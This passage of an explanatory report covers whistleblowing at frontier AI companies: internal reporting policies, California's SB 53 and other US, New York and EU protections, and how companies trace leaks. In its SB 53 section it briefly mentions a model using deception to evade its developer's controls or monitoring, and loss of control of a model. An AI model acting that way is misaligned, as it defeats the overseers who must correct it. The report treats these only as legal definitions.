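To investigate the memo, an investigator would collect the test logs, the drafts of the public statement and the record of who approved the safeguards, then interview the people involved. But almost every question reveals something about the reporter. If only six people saw the test results, asking about a particular result narrows the possible reporters to those six.

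The Directive forbids the employer to reveal the reporter's identity, or information from which someone could deduce it, to anyone beyond authorised staff without the reporter's explicit consent, unless the law requires disclosure in an official investigation or court case. OpenAI includes a consent rule only in its policy's EU appendix. Elsewhere it promises to share information only with those who need to know, and says it has no access to metadata that would identify anonymous users of its hotline, the Integrity Line. SB 53 does not explicitly bar a company from trying to identify an anonymous reporter. LawAI notes that this is easier if the company opens the channel only to covered employees, because fewer people could have written the report.

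During an investigation, SB 53 requires monthly updates to the person who raised the concern, covering its status and the action taken. The Directive allows up to three months from acknowledgement for feedback, which must cover what the employer has done or plans to do, and why. OpenAI promises an update on misconduct reports within 30 days, unless there are extenuating circumstances. In some cases, including complaints of retaliation, it may also contact the person 30 to 45 days after closing the case to ask about retaliation. For a safety concern, it promises only to tell the person when the review has ended. Its written timetable therefore doesn't cover reports of possible catastrophe, which are central to SB 53. OpenAI may send monthly updates on these in practice, but employees can't tell from the policy.

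At least once a quarter, a large frontier developer must share the disclosures and its responses with its officers and directors. It need not share them with an officer or director whom a covered employee has accused of wrongdoing. This safeguard is limited, because it does not forbid anyone to show the accused executive the report or stop that executive from running the process. Anthropic promises its board quarterly updates on all reports of noncompliance, substantiated or not, and prompt notice of any substantiated report that involves a material safety risk. OpenAI may notify its board's Audit Committee of serious allegations, and Compliance may take a safety concern to the Safety and Security Committee, but the company's policy does not provide for regular reports to either committee.

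After a case closes, the Directive requires the employer to keep a record of every report it received, though for no longer than is necessary and proportionate. When someone reports orally, the employer must let that person check, correct and sign any transcript or minutes. SB 53 sets no retention period for internal reports, although it requires developers to keep for five years unredacted versions of the safety documents they publish. Anthropic commits to documenting each report and its findings but does not specify how long it will keep these records. A company that expects a lawsuit will need to keep the file anyway, under a litigation hold.

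### What the companies have published

By January 2026, only OpenAI and Anthropic had published substantive whistleblowing policies, while Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had not, according to AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026). The best evidence on those three comes from the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Quality Analysis* (2025), which scored companies in November 2025 on matters such as whom a policy protects. The institute also collected companies' own descriptions of policies that outsiders could not read. In its *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), for instance, xAI said it had a non-public policy that applied only to its own employees. A high score for an unpublished policy may therefore depend heavily on what the company chose to tell the institute.

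| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who may report | All personnel, including interns and contractors; more groups in the EU | Staff; research partners apparently included in the December 2025 policy | Not published; Future of Life Institute scored coverage 10 out of 10 | Not published; coverage scored 2 | Employees only, according to its July 2025 survey answer; coverage scored 2 |
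| About what | Misconduct and AI safety concerns | Breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy; unpublished policies cover the rest | Not published | Not published | Not published |
| To whom | Managers, Compliance, HR, Legal, security investigators or the Integrity Line for misconduct; normal discussion, Compliance or the Integrity Line for safety | The Responsible Scaling Officer or another executive | Not published | Not published | Not published |
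| Anonymity | Yes, with two-way messages | Yes | Not published | Not published | Not published |
| Independent recipient | Compliance, whose independence from management is unclear | A board member, if the report concerns the responsible officer | Not published | Not published | Not published |
| Reports outside the company | Free to go to authorities, including Congress, without telling OpenAI | No non-disparagement terms that could impede public safety warnings | Information on outside channels scored 10 | Scored 5 | Scored 3 |
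| Published statistics | None | No regular figures; some information given informally in a review with METR | None | None | None |

The last row matters because a policy is only a promise about how the channel will work. AIWI's *AI Companies*, an appeal for firms to publish their policies, compares six companies and finds that none publishes outcomes. AIWI wants companies to release the number of reports, the share that are anonymous, rates of retaliation and reporters' satisfaction with the process. The number of reports alone would be hard to interpret, since a low number could mean that there are few problems or that staff are afraid to report them. The share of anonymous reports would probably be more useful, because people who trust a channel have less reason to hide their names. From 2027, California's Attorney General must produce an annual summary of the reports that covered employees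 make to the state, but it will not include reports made only within companies.

Google had the highest average in the institute's scoring, at 4.9, followed by OpenAI at 4.8 and Anthropic at 4.7. Meta scored 2.2 and xAI 1.0. The gaps between the top three are too small to mean much, and the scores predate both OpenAI's current policy and Anthropic's first published one. Google ranked first despite scoring 2 for how easily people could find its policy. Meta scored 8 on that measure, although AIWI said Meta had published no policy. The institute may have given Meta credit for more general documents.

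AIWI's own assessment is more detailed, but covers only OpenAI. AIWI judged the company's 2024 policy against Transparency International's principles and the EU Directive, with help from a business ethics professor, lawyers and whistleblower advocates. Two of those reviewers belong to the organisation that hosts AIWI. AIWI gave OpenAI the results, and on 27 January 2026 published a preliminary review of the new policy, which had grown from three pages to 13. The new policy significantly or partially addressed 8 of AIWI's 13 recommendations, including three of the five AIWI considered critical. OpenAI said that it had begun the revision before it received the findings, so the changes can't all be attributed to AIWI.

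AIWI also compared OpenAI's policy with SB 53 and found no commitment to monthly updates, quarterly reports to officers and directors, annual notice to employees of their rights, or a separate route for complaints about senior leaders. The policy does let all staff use the anonymous channel, which goes further than the law requires. AIWI called the policy the most comprehensive of any frontier company's, but the only other published policy was Anthropic's partial one. AIWI reviewed the document and did not test how OpenAI handles real reports.

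When AIWI asked firms to publish their policies in 2025, one firm, which The Information did not name, sent it a cease-and-desist letter. Companies can also abandon promises they have published. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute's reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier safety commitments, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). Those commitments did not concern whistleblowing, but a company can rewrite a voluntary reporting policy just as easily. It can't change SB 53's requirement for monthly updates or the Directive's deadlines.

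### What belongs in the case file

Neither law lists what a case file should contain. But without a decent one, a company can't show that it met its deadlines, and an employee can't show that it ignored a warning. A good file holds:

- the report exactly as it arrived, with its attachments and the date and time;
- the name of the person who took the case, and the result of the conflict check;
- the evidence, with a note of where each item came from;
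- each decision, including a decision to do nothing, with its date, who made it and the reasons;
- all messages to and from the reporter;
- an access log of who opened the file, when and for what purpose.

When recording a decision, people are most tempted to skip the reasons for it. Suppose the company decides to keep the memo's model on sale. A director can't tell why from a record that says only "Reviewed, no further action." If the investigator writes that three outside testers spent two weeks trying to get around the safeguards and failed, the director can ask who the testers were, and someone can repeat the exercise when the next model comes out. A reason that specific is also much harder to invent a year later, when a court asks for one.

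The reporter's name, if the company knows it, should be kept in a separate, more tightly controlled record, with only a case number in the main file. The tenth page of the memo, which describes the model's design, should also be kept separately under tighter control, because directors and HR staff do not need it to judge whether the company misled the public, and each extra copy increases the risk of a leak.

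### Keeping the file away from leak investigators

If a newspaper reports on the cyberattack test a month after the memo arrives, the people looking for the source will want to know who had seen the results and who was unhappy about them. They could find both answers in the case file, so they should not have access to it. If they read it, the memo's author becomes a suspect for using the channel the company told staff to use. Colleagues who realize this will keep their concerns to themselves or take them elsewhere.

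The separation can't be total, because if the newspaper prints passages from the memo, investigators legitimately need to know who received copies, including the people handling the case. Someone outside both teams, such as an outside lawyer who answers to a board committee, could take specific written questions, answer them as narrowly as possible and record each exchange in the access log.

OpenAI's policy allows only people with a need to know to see reports, but it does not describe a barrier of this sort. It classes leaks to the media and the use of unapproved communication channels as misconduct. It also lists Global Security Investigations, the team that questioned the three researchers before their dismissal in autumn 2026, as one of the places where staff can report misconduct. The overlap has an innocent explanation, since a security team is a sensible place to report a theft. Nothing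 made public suggests that the team used anyone's internal report in that inquiry. But an employee with a complaint about, say, an executive who ignored a security warning would have good reason to avoid that team.

The problems are more serious when the same executives control both processes. Suppose the executive who approved the model's release also oversees Compliance and Security. The memo reaches that executive as a complaint about the release. When the newspaper story appears, the executive can order a leak inquiry, suggest where it should begin and approve the penalty, while a subordinate closes the complaint for lack of evidence. Each step could comply with the written procedure. The quarterly report might not help either. SB 53's exception for accused officers does not apply if the memo criticises a decision without accusing anyone of wrongdoing, so the executive would receive the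 report along with the other recipients.

Leopold Aschenbrenner says his security memo to OpenAI's board counted against him in a leak case in 2024, though his account is disputed.

Control of the reporting channel by the legal department is also a problem, because a company's lawyers owe their duty to the company and may have to defend it if the person who raised the concern sues. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* criticized OpenAI's 2024 policy for this, since reports ran through the legal team. The 2026 policy gives the central role to Compliance, which AIWI considers only a partial fix. A more convincing fix would be to give the channel its own budget and a head whom only a board committee can dismiss.

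A barrier and an accurate log also protect a company that has done nothing wrong. If it dismisses the memo's author for sending model designs to a rival, the author may sue and claim that the warning was the real reason. If the log shows that nobody who investigated the leak or chose the penalty had opened the case file, the company has more than those people's word that they did not know about the warning. The employee can use the file to prove what the warning contained, that it came before anyone suspected a leak, and how long the company took to answer it.

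The log isn't conclusive, because a manager can hear about a complaint in conversation, and a company that controls its own log can alter it. A copy held by an outsider is harder to dispute. Anthropic already takes anonymous reports through NAVEX, an outside supplier, and a similar arrangement could give both sides a dated record that no manager under criticism can edit.

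## Which disclosures the law protects

Whether a company can legally punish whoever wrote the ten-page memo depends on where that person works, what the memo alleges and who received it. The United States has no single whistleblower law for private employees. Sayidali and colleagues explain that federal statutes protect reports about particular kinds of wrongdoing, such as securities fraud, and most state laws protect only reports that someone broke the law. Many warnings about AI fit neither description because they concern dangers that aren't yet illegal.

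### California's general law

In mid-2025, before SB 53 passed, Bullock and Arnold called California's general whistleblower statute, Labor Code section 1102.5, the most important existing protection for staff at frontier AI companies. The statute, reproduced in Justia's *2024 California Code* (2024), covers employees in any industry and any job.

Section 1102.5 forbids employers from retaliating against an employee for reporting a problem to the police or another public agency, to a superior, or to a colleague who can investigate or correct it. It also protects employees who testify before a public body holding an inquiry. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the information reveals a violation of a statute, rule or regulation, but the belief does not have to be correct. The protection also covers employees whose job is to find such problems, including many safety researchers.

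An employer also breaks the law if it punishes someone because it believes that the person went to an agency or might do so. This matters in leak investigations, which often begin with a list of suspects. If a regulator opens an inquiry and the company fires the engineer it believes tipped off the regulator, the company can't defend itself by proving that the engineer never contacted anyone. In *People ex rel. Garcia-Brower v. Kolla's* (2023), the California Supreme Court held that a report can qualify for protection even if the recipient already knew about the problem.

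The main weakness of section 1102.5 is that it protects only reports about a breach of law. A detailed report that a model's safeguards are weak may not allege one. Bullock and Arnold thought it highly uncertain whether the company in their cyberattack example had broken the law, so they doubted that an employee fired for reporting it would have any recourse. SB 53 has since improved that employee's position by forbidding frontier developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. An employee who reports a statement that violates this rule is now reporting a breach of state law.

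The tenth page of the memo, which describes the model's design, raises a different problem. Section 1102.5 does not apply to an employer's action against an employee who violates the confidentiality of trade secret information. A company could argue that it dismissed the author for disclosing the design, not for the other nine pages. The wording leaves unclear whether this exception applies when a trade secret is part of the evidence for a genuine report. An employee who can make the case without the design would be wise to leave it out.

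An employee who wins can recover attorney's fees and a penalty of up to $10,000 per violation, in addition to remedies such as lost pay. The penalty alone would hardly deter an AI company. In *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) cite self-reported figures that put median total pay for Anthropic's engineers at about $557,000 a year, so $10,000 is less than a week's pay for a typical engineer there.

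### What SB 53 adds, and for whom

SB 53 protects some reports of danger even when nobody has broken the law. According to the text AGORA publishes, a frontier developer may not retaliate against a covered employee for reporting what they have reasonable cause to believe is a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk or a breach of the law's transparency rules. Nor may it use a contract or policy to prevent such a report. Both prohibitions apply to all frontier developers, not only large ones.

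The employee can report to the state Attorney General, a federal authority, a person with authority over the employee, or another covered employee who can investigate or correct the problem. California's Office of Emergency Services is not on this list, although SB 53 makes it responsible for receiving reports of critical safety incidents, including from the public. An employee who writes to that office would have to rely on section 1102.5, which covers reports to any government agency but only if they concern a breach of law, so the Attorney General is the safer choice. Reports from covered employees are exempt from California's public records law, and officials must consider the risk to trade secrets before passing the reports on.

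Covered employees are those whose job is to deal with the risk of critical safety incidents. The statute defines these incidents as:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their theft or alteration, that results in death, injury or property damage;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury;
- a model's use of deception to get around its developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

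The definition clearly covers a researcher who tests models for deception. It probably also covers a security engineer who guards the weights, since that work reduces the risk of a damaging theft, but probably not a sales engineer who happens to see the test results. It does not mention contractors, and it leaves out the employees of an outside evaluator, who may know as much about a model's dangers as anyone at the company.

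The danger also has to involve more than 50 casualties or over $1 billion in damage from a single incident. A fall in a company's share value does not count towards the damage. Bullock and Arnold's hypothetical attacks would cause tens of millions of dollars in damage and cripple critical infrastructure. Besides the problem that a human would be directing the attack, the memo would describe too little harm to qualify unless the infrastructure failure killed people or cost vastly more. The memo's author needs only reasonable cause to believe that the danger meets this test, but few employees can estimate the cost of a disaster that hasn't happened.

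*California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reported criticism that late amendments had narrowed who was eligible and weakened safeguards that critics wanted. The law's best defence is that it preserves section 1102.5 for employees who are not eligible and specifically mentions their right to report violations of SB 53. A sales engineer who notices a misleading safety statement can therefore report it and keep some protection.

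That answers only part of the criticism, because the same engineer has no protection under either law when a real danger breaks no law. In its findings, the legislature also called for "targeted interventions" that balance AI's benefits against its risks and avoid burdening smaller companies. Avoiding that burden is a fair reason to exempt a start-up from paperwork, but a weak reason to deny protection to most of the staff of a company that SB 53 already regulates. As Bullock and Arnold point out about whistleblower laws generally, a company can comply simply by not retaliating.

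A covered employee who sues can ask for a temporary order, for example to stay in the job while the case continues. The court must consider the chilling effect on other covered employees when it decides, and an appeal does not suspend the order. The company can still discipline the employee for unrelated conduct. A successful plaintiff can recover attorney's fees, and the burden of proof favours employees in some respects. SB 53's civil penalties of up to $1 million apply to failures such as not reporting an incident or making a false statement about safety, but not to retaliation.

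### Securities law and confidentiality in investigations

No current federal law was written for people who report AI dangers. Securities law protects some of them because a false statement about safety can mislead an AI company's investors.

Rule 21F-17 of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) forbids anyone to impede a person from communicating directly with SEC staff about a possible securities violation, including by enforcing or threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. The rule applies to both private and listed companies. In 2023 the SEC fined Monolith Resources, a privately held energy company, $225,000 over separation agreements that made departing employees give up whistleblower awards. Only the SEC can enforce the rule, so a dismissed employee cannot use it to claim lost pay.

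The SEC's first case under the rule concerned internal investigations. KBR, an engineering company in Houston, had made witnesses sign a statement that forbade them to discuss their interviews or the subject matter without permission from its legal department, and warned that they could lose their jobs if they did. In 2015 the SEC found that this broke the rule, even though it knew of no witness whom the statement had silenced. KBR paid $130,000 without admitting or denying the findings, and added wording to tell employees that they could report to government agencies without asking first.

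Leak investigators at an AI company have good reason to ask witnesses for discretion, since a suspect who hears about the questions may delete messages or agree on a story with someone else. They can still ask after the KBR case, but the request needs an explicit exception for reports to the SEC. The exception should also cover other agencies, because both section 1102.5 and SB 53 forbid company rules that stop employees from making protected reports to the authorities.

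OpenAI faced a complaint about similar restrictions in July 2024, two months after the dispute over its exit agreements. Whistleblower Network News' *Following Whistleblower Disclosure, Senators Demand Answers from OpenAI* (2024) reports that anonymous whistleblowers told the SEC that the company's severance, nondisclosure and employee agreements could penalise people who took concerns to federal regulators. OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the company had removed non-disparagement terms from its departure process. This did not fully answer the complaint, because a confidentiality clause can discourage someone from contacting a regulator even if the contract permits criticism.

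Five senators, led by Brian Schatz, asked OpenAI to remove any other provisions that could be used against employees who raised concerns. Stephen Kohn, the whistleblowers' lawyer, said this would not be enough to undo the chilling effect. The complaint alleges but does not establish that OpenAI broke the rule. Still, it shows why a company that withdraws one notorious clause should review the rest of its contracts.

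Section 806 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 gives whistleblowers at public companies their own legal claim. It covers staff at Meta and at Alphabet, which owns Google, and has covered Anthropic's staff since the company went public in November 2026. According to Gitau and colleagues, the senators who wrote the provision complained that the Labor Department had dismissed more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 cases, many because the employee worked for a private subsidiary. Congress extended the law to subsidiaries in 2010, which helps Google DeepMind's American staff.

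Section 806 protects employees who report what they reasonably believe to be mail, wire, bank or securities fraud, or a breach of SEC rules or federal law on fraud against shareholders. Reporting only that a model is dangerous doesn't qualify, but reporting that a listed company lied about its safety tests might, if investors would have cared about the truth. The employee can report to a federal agency, to a member or committee of Congress, or to a supervisor or someone else at the company with power to investigate. The remedies include reinstatement, legal costs and back pay with interest, but the employee must complain to the Labor Department within 180 days.

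Sarbanes-Oxley's list of people and bodies to whom employees can make protected disclosures does not include reporters. In *Tides v. Boeing* (2011), two Boeing auditors gave a Seattle newspaper information about what they considered weak financial controls. The federal appeals court that covers California held that the law did not protect them. It rejected the argument that their disclosures qualified because a news story might eventually bring the information to Congress.

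OpenAI is still privately held, so its employees generally can't use section 806. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 bans retaliation by private companies too and offers double back pay. But in *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers* (2018), the Supreme Court limited this protection to people who have reported to the SEC. An OpenAI employee who thinks the company has misled its investors but tells only a manager has no protection under Dodd-Frank.

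### Immunity for disclosing a trade secret

An employee may need to show an official a model's design to prove that the company lied about it. Section 1833(b) of title 18 of the US Code, which Congress added in 2016, gives people immunity under federal and state trade secret laws for such disclosures. The immunity applies when a person discloses a secret in confidence to a federal, state or local official, or to a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. It also covers disclosures in documents filed under seal in a lawsuit. Individuals generally can use it, including contractors and former employees.

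Immunity from a trade secret claim doesn't protect the employee's job. The employee needs a law against retaliation for that, and section 1102.5 has an exception for trade secrets. SB 53 has no such exception, so an employee it covers has a stronger argument than an uncovered colleague who sends the same ten pages to the Attorney General. Section 1833(b) also does not excuse someone who broke into a system to get the document, and it does not expressly mention claims for breach of contract.

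The word "solely" can also make immunity harder to claim. An employee who copies hundreds of files but gives only six to a lawyer will find it hard to explain why they kept the rest. In *Unum Group v. Loftus* (2016), a federal court in Massachusetts refused to dismiss an insurer's suit against an employee who had taken documents and given them to his lawyer, because the court did not yet have the facts needed to establish immunity. An employee with a good claim to immunity may still have to pay to defend a lawsuit before a court recognizes that claim.

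Employers must mention the immunity in any agreement with an employee that governs confidential information, or refer in the agreement to a policy that does. A company that does neither cannot recover exemplary damages or attorney's fees from that employee under the federal trade secret statute.

### The AI Whistleblower Protection Act

The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), a bill in the U.S. Congress, would fill many of these gaps. Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, introduced it on 15 May 2025 with three Democrats and two other Republicans as sponsors. It would protect current and former employees and independent contractors, whatever their role. They could report to a regulator, a law enforcement agency, the Attorney General or any member of Congress, or inside the company to a supervisor or someone with authority to act. They would have to reasonably believe that they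 were reporting an *AI violation* or an *AI security vulnerability*.

An AI violation means a breach of federal law connected with AI, or a failure to respond appropriately to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security. An AI security vulnerability is a lapse that could let someone steal advanced AI technology. The second category would fit a warning like Leopold Aschenbrenner's to OpenAI's board about foreign infiltration, which described a risk but did not necessarily allege that anyone had broken the law.

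An employee who suffered retaliation would file a complaint with the Labor Department. If the department had not decided within 180 days, the employee could sue in federal court and request a jury trial. The remedies would include reinstatement, double back pay with interest, and compensation that covers legal costs. No contract could waive these rights or force the employee into arbitration first.

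Supporters of the bill mainly argue that insiders often know about a danger before anyone else and that protecting them places very little burden on companies. Bullock and Arnold note that even in the closely regulated securities industry, the SEC has paid more than $2.2 billion to over 444 whistleblowers since 2012. Similar protections already exist for federal employees who report substantial and specific dangers and for railway workers who report hazardous conditions. Senator Chuck Grassley argues in his office's *ICYMI Grassley Discusses AI Whistleblower Protection Act During A Starting Point Interview* that nondisclosure agreements keep people from telling Congress about wrongdoing, and that government is a legitimate referee in a free market.

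Bullock and Arnold take seriously the risk that a disgruntled employee could use such a law as cover for handing secrets to a competitor, but they think the bill deals with it by protecting only reports made to officials or within the company. This limit also leaves reports to journalists and watchdog groups unprotected.

The bill has wide support but has moved slowly. Twenty-two groups wrote to the chairman of the Senate committee handling it to express their support, according to *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, from Senator Chuck Grassley's office. In June 2026, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons, a Democrat, proposed nearly identical terms as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Sayidali and colleagues considered the amendment the best chance of a vote.

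In late September, Grassley tried to pass the bill by unanimous consent, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). This procedure is quick, but any one senator can block it, as CBS News' *Senate Democrat blocks House-passed bill to shield Americans* explains about a different bill. The attempt failed, and the bill was still pending on 5 November. If this Congress does not pass it, a member will have to reintroduce it in the next one.

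Gitau and colleagues support the bill but want to change much of it. Their most important objection is to the phrase about failing to "appropriately respond" to a danger. An employee would have to show both that the danger existed and that the company had handled it badly, and no comparable federal law requires the second part. In the memo example, the company responded by adding safeguards that its employees considered easy to get around. It could argue that this response was appropriate and that the memo's author therefore had no protection. Deleting the phrase would remove this problem, which the bill's reasonable-belief test would only reduce.

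They also want to protect anyone who has access to a non-public AI system under a written agreement. At present, an evaluator's employee would be protected against their employer but not against the developer whose misconduct they might report. The developer can't fire the employee, but it can withdraw their access or press the evaluator to take them off the project. This is a strong argument for the change, particularly now that developers are bringing evaluators into their offices.

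Other proposals would:

- cover breaches of state AI laws, such as SB 53, as well as federal ones;
- forbid contracts that discourage reports, on the model of Rule 21F-17, instead of only making waivers unenforceable afterwards;
- count equity in back pay, because it makes up 44 to 57% of pay in the Anthropic figures and courts have not settled how to treat unvested shares;
- fine companies up to 1% of worldwide annual revenue per violation, which would be $50 million for a company with revenue of $5 billion;
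- protect employees whose visas depend on the employer.

The boldest proposal would protect some disclosures to the public. An employee could go to the press if official channels had failed, or if they reasonably believed that those channels would be useless or that the danger was imminent and serious. The protection would not cover classified information. Gitau and colleagues accept that this would be unprecedented in the United States. It would help employees whose warnings had been ignored, but it would also let employees who are impatient with a slow investigation decide that it had failed. A fixed time limit for the official response would be easier to apply than the "reasonable period" they propose.

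Congress could also reduce employees' existing protection. The Great American AI Act, a draft that its sponsors have since split into separate bills, includes whistleblower protections, but it would also override for three years state laws on how companies build AI models. One sponsor's office says it would replace the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois with federal rules (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Section 1102.5 would probably survive because it is a general employment law. But it would protect fewer disclosures if SB 53's ban on misleading safety statements disappeared without a federal equivalent, because employees would have one less kind of legal violation to report.

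### New York and Europe

New York Attorney General Letitia James issued an alert in 2026 asking people who know of unsafe or illegal conduct at AI companies to file confidential complaints through her office's secure portal. According to Mondaq, she cited state data security law, federal law on computer hacking and her broad civil powers. She will also enforce the state's RAISE Act, which from 1 January 2027 requires large AI developers to publish their safety measures and promptly report incidents.

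The alert gives employees somewhere to send a complaint, but their protection comes from section 740 of New York's Labor Law, which covers employees, former employees and individual contractors who report to a supervisor or public body. They must reasonably believe either that the employer has broken the law or that its conduct poses a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. New York therefore already protects reports of conduct that is dangerous but legal, without SB 53's threshold of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. Remedies can include reinstatement, lost pay and punitive damages.

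However, an employee who goes straight to the portal may lose protection, because Section 740 generally requires a good-faith effort to tell the employer before going to a public body, except in cases such as an imminent and serious danger or a likely cover-up. It is also doubtful whether someone who works only in San Francisco can rely on New York's employment law, even if the attorney general would welcome their report.

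In the European Union, the Whistleblower Directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since 2 August 2026, when article 87 of the Act took effect. Before then, an employee had to tie an AI complaint to another subject the Directive covered, such as product safety. The AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce *systemic risks*, meaning large-scale harms to public health or security, for example. A memo about weak safeguards against cyberattacks could describe a breach of that duty without predicting a number of deaths.

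The Directive protects employees, former employees, contractors and people who work for a company's suppliers, if they had reasonable grounds to believe their information was true. They can report within the company or to an outside authority. They can also go public if official channels fail to act in time, or if they reasonably believe there is an imminent danger to the public. A person who meets these conditions may disclose a trade secret if doing so is necessary to reveal the breach. National laws must provide remedies, including compensation and temporary relief.

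These rights depend on the laws of individual member states, so an employee in Dublin has a much clearer claim than a colleague in California who reports the same breach to a European regulator. In Britain, where the Directive does not apply, the Employment Rights Act 1996 protects workers who reasonably believe that their disclosure reveals a danger to health or safety and is in the public interest. It can also protect disclosures to journalists, but only under strict conditions.

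### One memo, five recipients

Suppose the memo's author works in California on the safety team of a publicly traded frontier developer, and reasonably believes that the company has lied in public about a catastrophic risk. The company has not authorized sending the memo to anyone outside. The table shows whether each US law now in force would protect the author.

| Recipient | Labor Code 1102.5 | SB 53 | Sarbanes-Oxley | Trade-secret immunity | What is unsettled |
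|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manager | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the lie could be a fraud on investors | Not needed, since the design stays in the company | Whether investors would care enough about the safety tests |
| Board | Probably | Probably | Probably, on the same condition | Not needed | Whether one outside director counts as a person with authority over the employee |
| State attorney general | Yes, with doubt about the design page | Yes | No, because the outside recipients are federal | Yes, if sent in confidence and only to report a suspected violation | Whether the company may dismiss the author for including the design |
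| Outside evaluator | No | No | No | No | Whether immunity for "indirect" disclosure applies if the evaluator passes the memo to an official |
| Journalist | No | No | No | No | Very little, after *Tides v. Boeing* |

Small changes in the facts would change several of these answers. If the author worked in sales, SB 53 would no longer apply, but section 1102.5 still would. If the memo described a catastrophic danger but no lie, SB 53 would be the only one of the three employment laws that clearly applied. If the danger were also below SB 53's threshold, none of the three clearly would. The federal bill would help in that last case, but it would not protect the author for writing to the evaluator or the journalist.

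Evaluators are the most awkward recipients, because many safety researchers talk to them as part of their work. The researchers' protection then depends on the company's permission, which may be informal or badly recorded. Mikita Balesni's conversations with an executive and a board member about his monitorability proposal could have been protected disclosures if he was warning of a catastrophic risk or a breach of law, but no public account establishes that he was. For sharing the proposal with Ryan Greenblatt, he would have to rely on the authorisation he says OpenAI gave him. An employee in his position should get written permission that specifies the recipient, the documents and the app to use.

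## How a company traces a suspected leak

Suppose a newspaper publishes parts of the ten-page memo about the cyberattack test. The company knows who received the memo and some of what it contained, but not who leaked it. Investigators usually work back from the published text to the people who could have supplied it, and interview people only once they have something specific to ask about.

### From a published secret to a list of names

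Investigators first establish exactly what was leaked. A news story may mix leaked facts with public information, the reporter's inferences and material from several people, so investigators go through it line by line and match each statement to internal documents. Details that changed between drafts are especially useful. For example, if a newspaper reports that a model completed 14 of 20 simulated attacks, and the company corrected that figure to 13 two days after the first draft, the source probably saw the first draft or spoke to someone who had. Investigators then examine the period between that draft and the story.

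Next, investigators list everyone who had access. The list should distinguish people who had permission to open the memo from those who did open it, and include those who heard about it in a meeting. Investigators can easily forget assistants, system administrators, contractors, directors and outside evaluators. The source may still not be on the list, because an intruder could have taken the memo or a colleague could have described it over lunch.

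Investigators then compare the list with the company's records for that period. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2024) of Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, describes the records Google kept. Google logged certain file transfers out of its network. It also kept one database of the times and places of badge scans, the internet addresses from which employees logged in, and their two-step login records. If someone's account connected from one place while their badge opened a door in another, the system alerted security staff. Messages on company systems can also show who discussed the document with whom. Stricter legal limits apply to private phones.

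A log ties an event to an account or a badge, but investigators still have to show who was using it and why. An engineer who opened a leaked memo three times the night before the story appeared may have been preparing for a meeting. Investigators should check the engineer's calendar for that meeting before they treat the activity as suspicious.

### Who runs the inquiry, and whom the lawyers represent

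A security team normally collects the technical records, and human resources handles employment matters. Company lawyers often direct the work if a lawsuit or a crime is possible, partly because *attorney-client privilege* may then let the company keep its communications with them out of court. If the suspicion involves a senior executive or the legal department, the company should bring in an outside law firm. That firm is more independent than a subordinate, but the company is still its client.

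When a company lawyer seems sympathetic and asks for the whole story, an employee can easily mistake the lawyer for their own adviser. American lawyers therefore begin such interviews with an *Upjohn warning*, explaining that they represent the company and not the interviewee. The warning is named after *Upjohn Co. v. United States* (1981), in which the Supreme Court held that attorney-client privilege could cover what a drug company's employees had told its lawyers during an internal inquiry. The privilege belongs to the company, which can waive it and give the employee's answers to prosecutors without asking the employee. It covers the conversation but not the underlying facts, so the employee remains free to report those facts to an agency.

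A security investigator who isn't a lawyer might not give such a warning, though the answers can harm the employee just as much. An employee of a private American company can generally refuse to answer, but an at-will employer can generally fire them for refusing. Anyone who thinks they are a suspect has good reason to consult their own lawyer before answering.

A fair interviewer begins with open questions about how the person used the document. The interviewer then shows them the specific records that need explaining, writes down the explanation and checks it. Interviewers should not ask whether someone has contacted a regulator. Knowing the answer won't help the company recover a secret, and it will make any later discipline look more like retaliation.

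### What Google missed in the Ding case

The court record of Google's investigation of Ding shows in unusual detail how the company traced a theft after almost missing most of it. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, Ding uploaded more than 500 confidential files to a personal cloud account between 21 May 2022 and 2 May 2023. Google did not notice these uploads at the time, but it detected others that he made to a second account on 2 December 2023.

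An internal investigator interviewed Ding on 8 December. Ding said he had copied the files as evidence of his work and did not intend to leave. He also signed a statement that he had searched his devices and accounts and permanently deleted all non-public information from his job. He did not mention the 500 earlier files or his roles at two Chinese technology companies.

His explanation was plausible, since people do save proof of their work before a promotion or a dispute, and a whistleblower might copy documents for a similar reason. But the investigator could question him only about the uploads Google knew about. The signed statement didn't secure the files either. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty Of Economic Espionage*, trial evidence showed that Ding downloaded the stolen secrets to his own computer less than two weeks before he resigned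 on 26 December, so he must have done this after signing the statement.

On 29 December Google learned that Ding had appeared at an investor conference in Beijing as the chief executive of a start-up. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Ex-Google engineer charged with stealing AI trade secrets* (2024), the company suspended his access, locked his laptop and searched his network history, where it found the earlier uploads. Investigators also watched video from the entrance to his building and saw another employee scanning Ding's badge on days when Ding was in China. The Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) searched his home on 6 January 2024, the day before he was booked to fly to Beijing on a one-way ticket.

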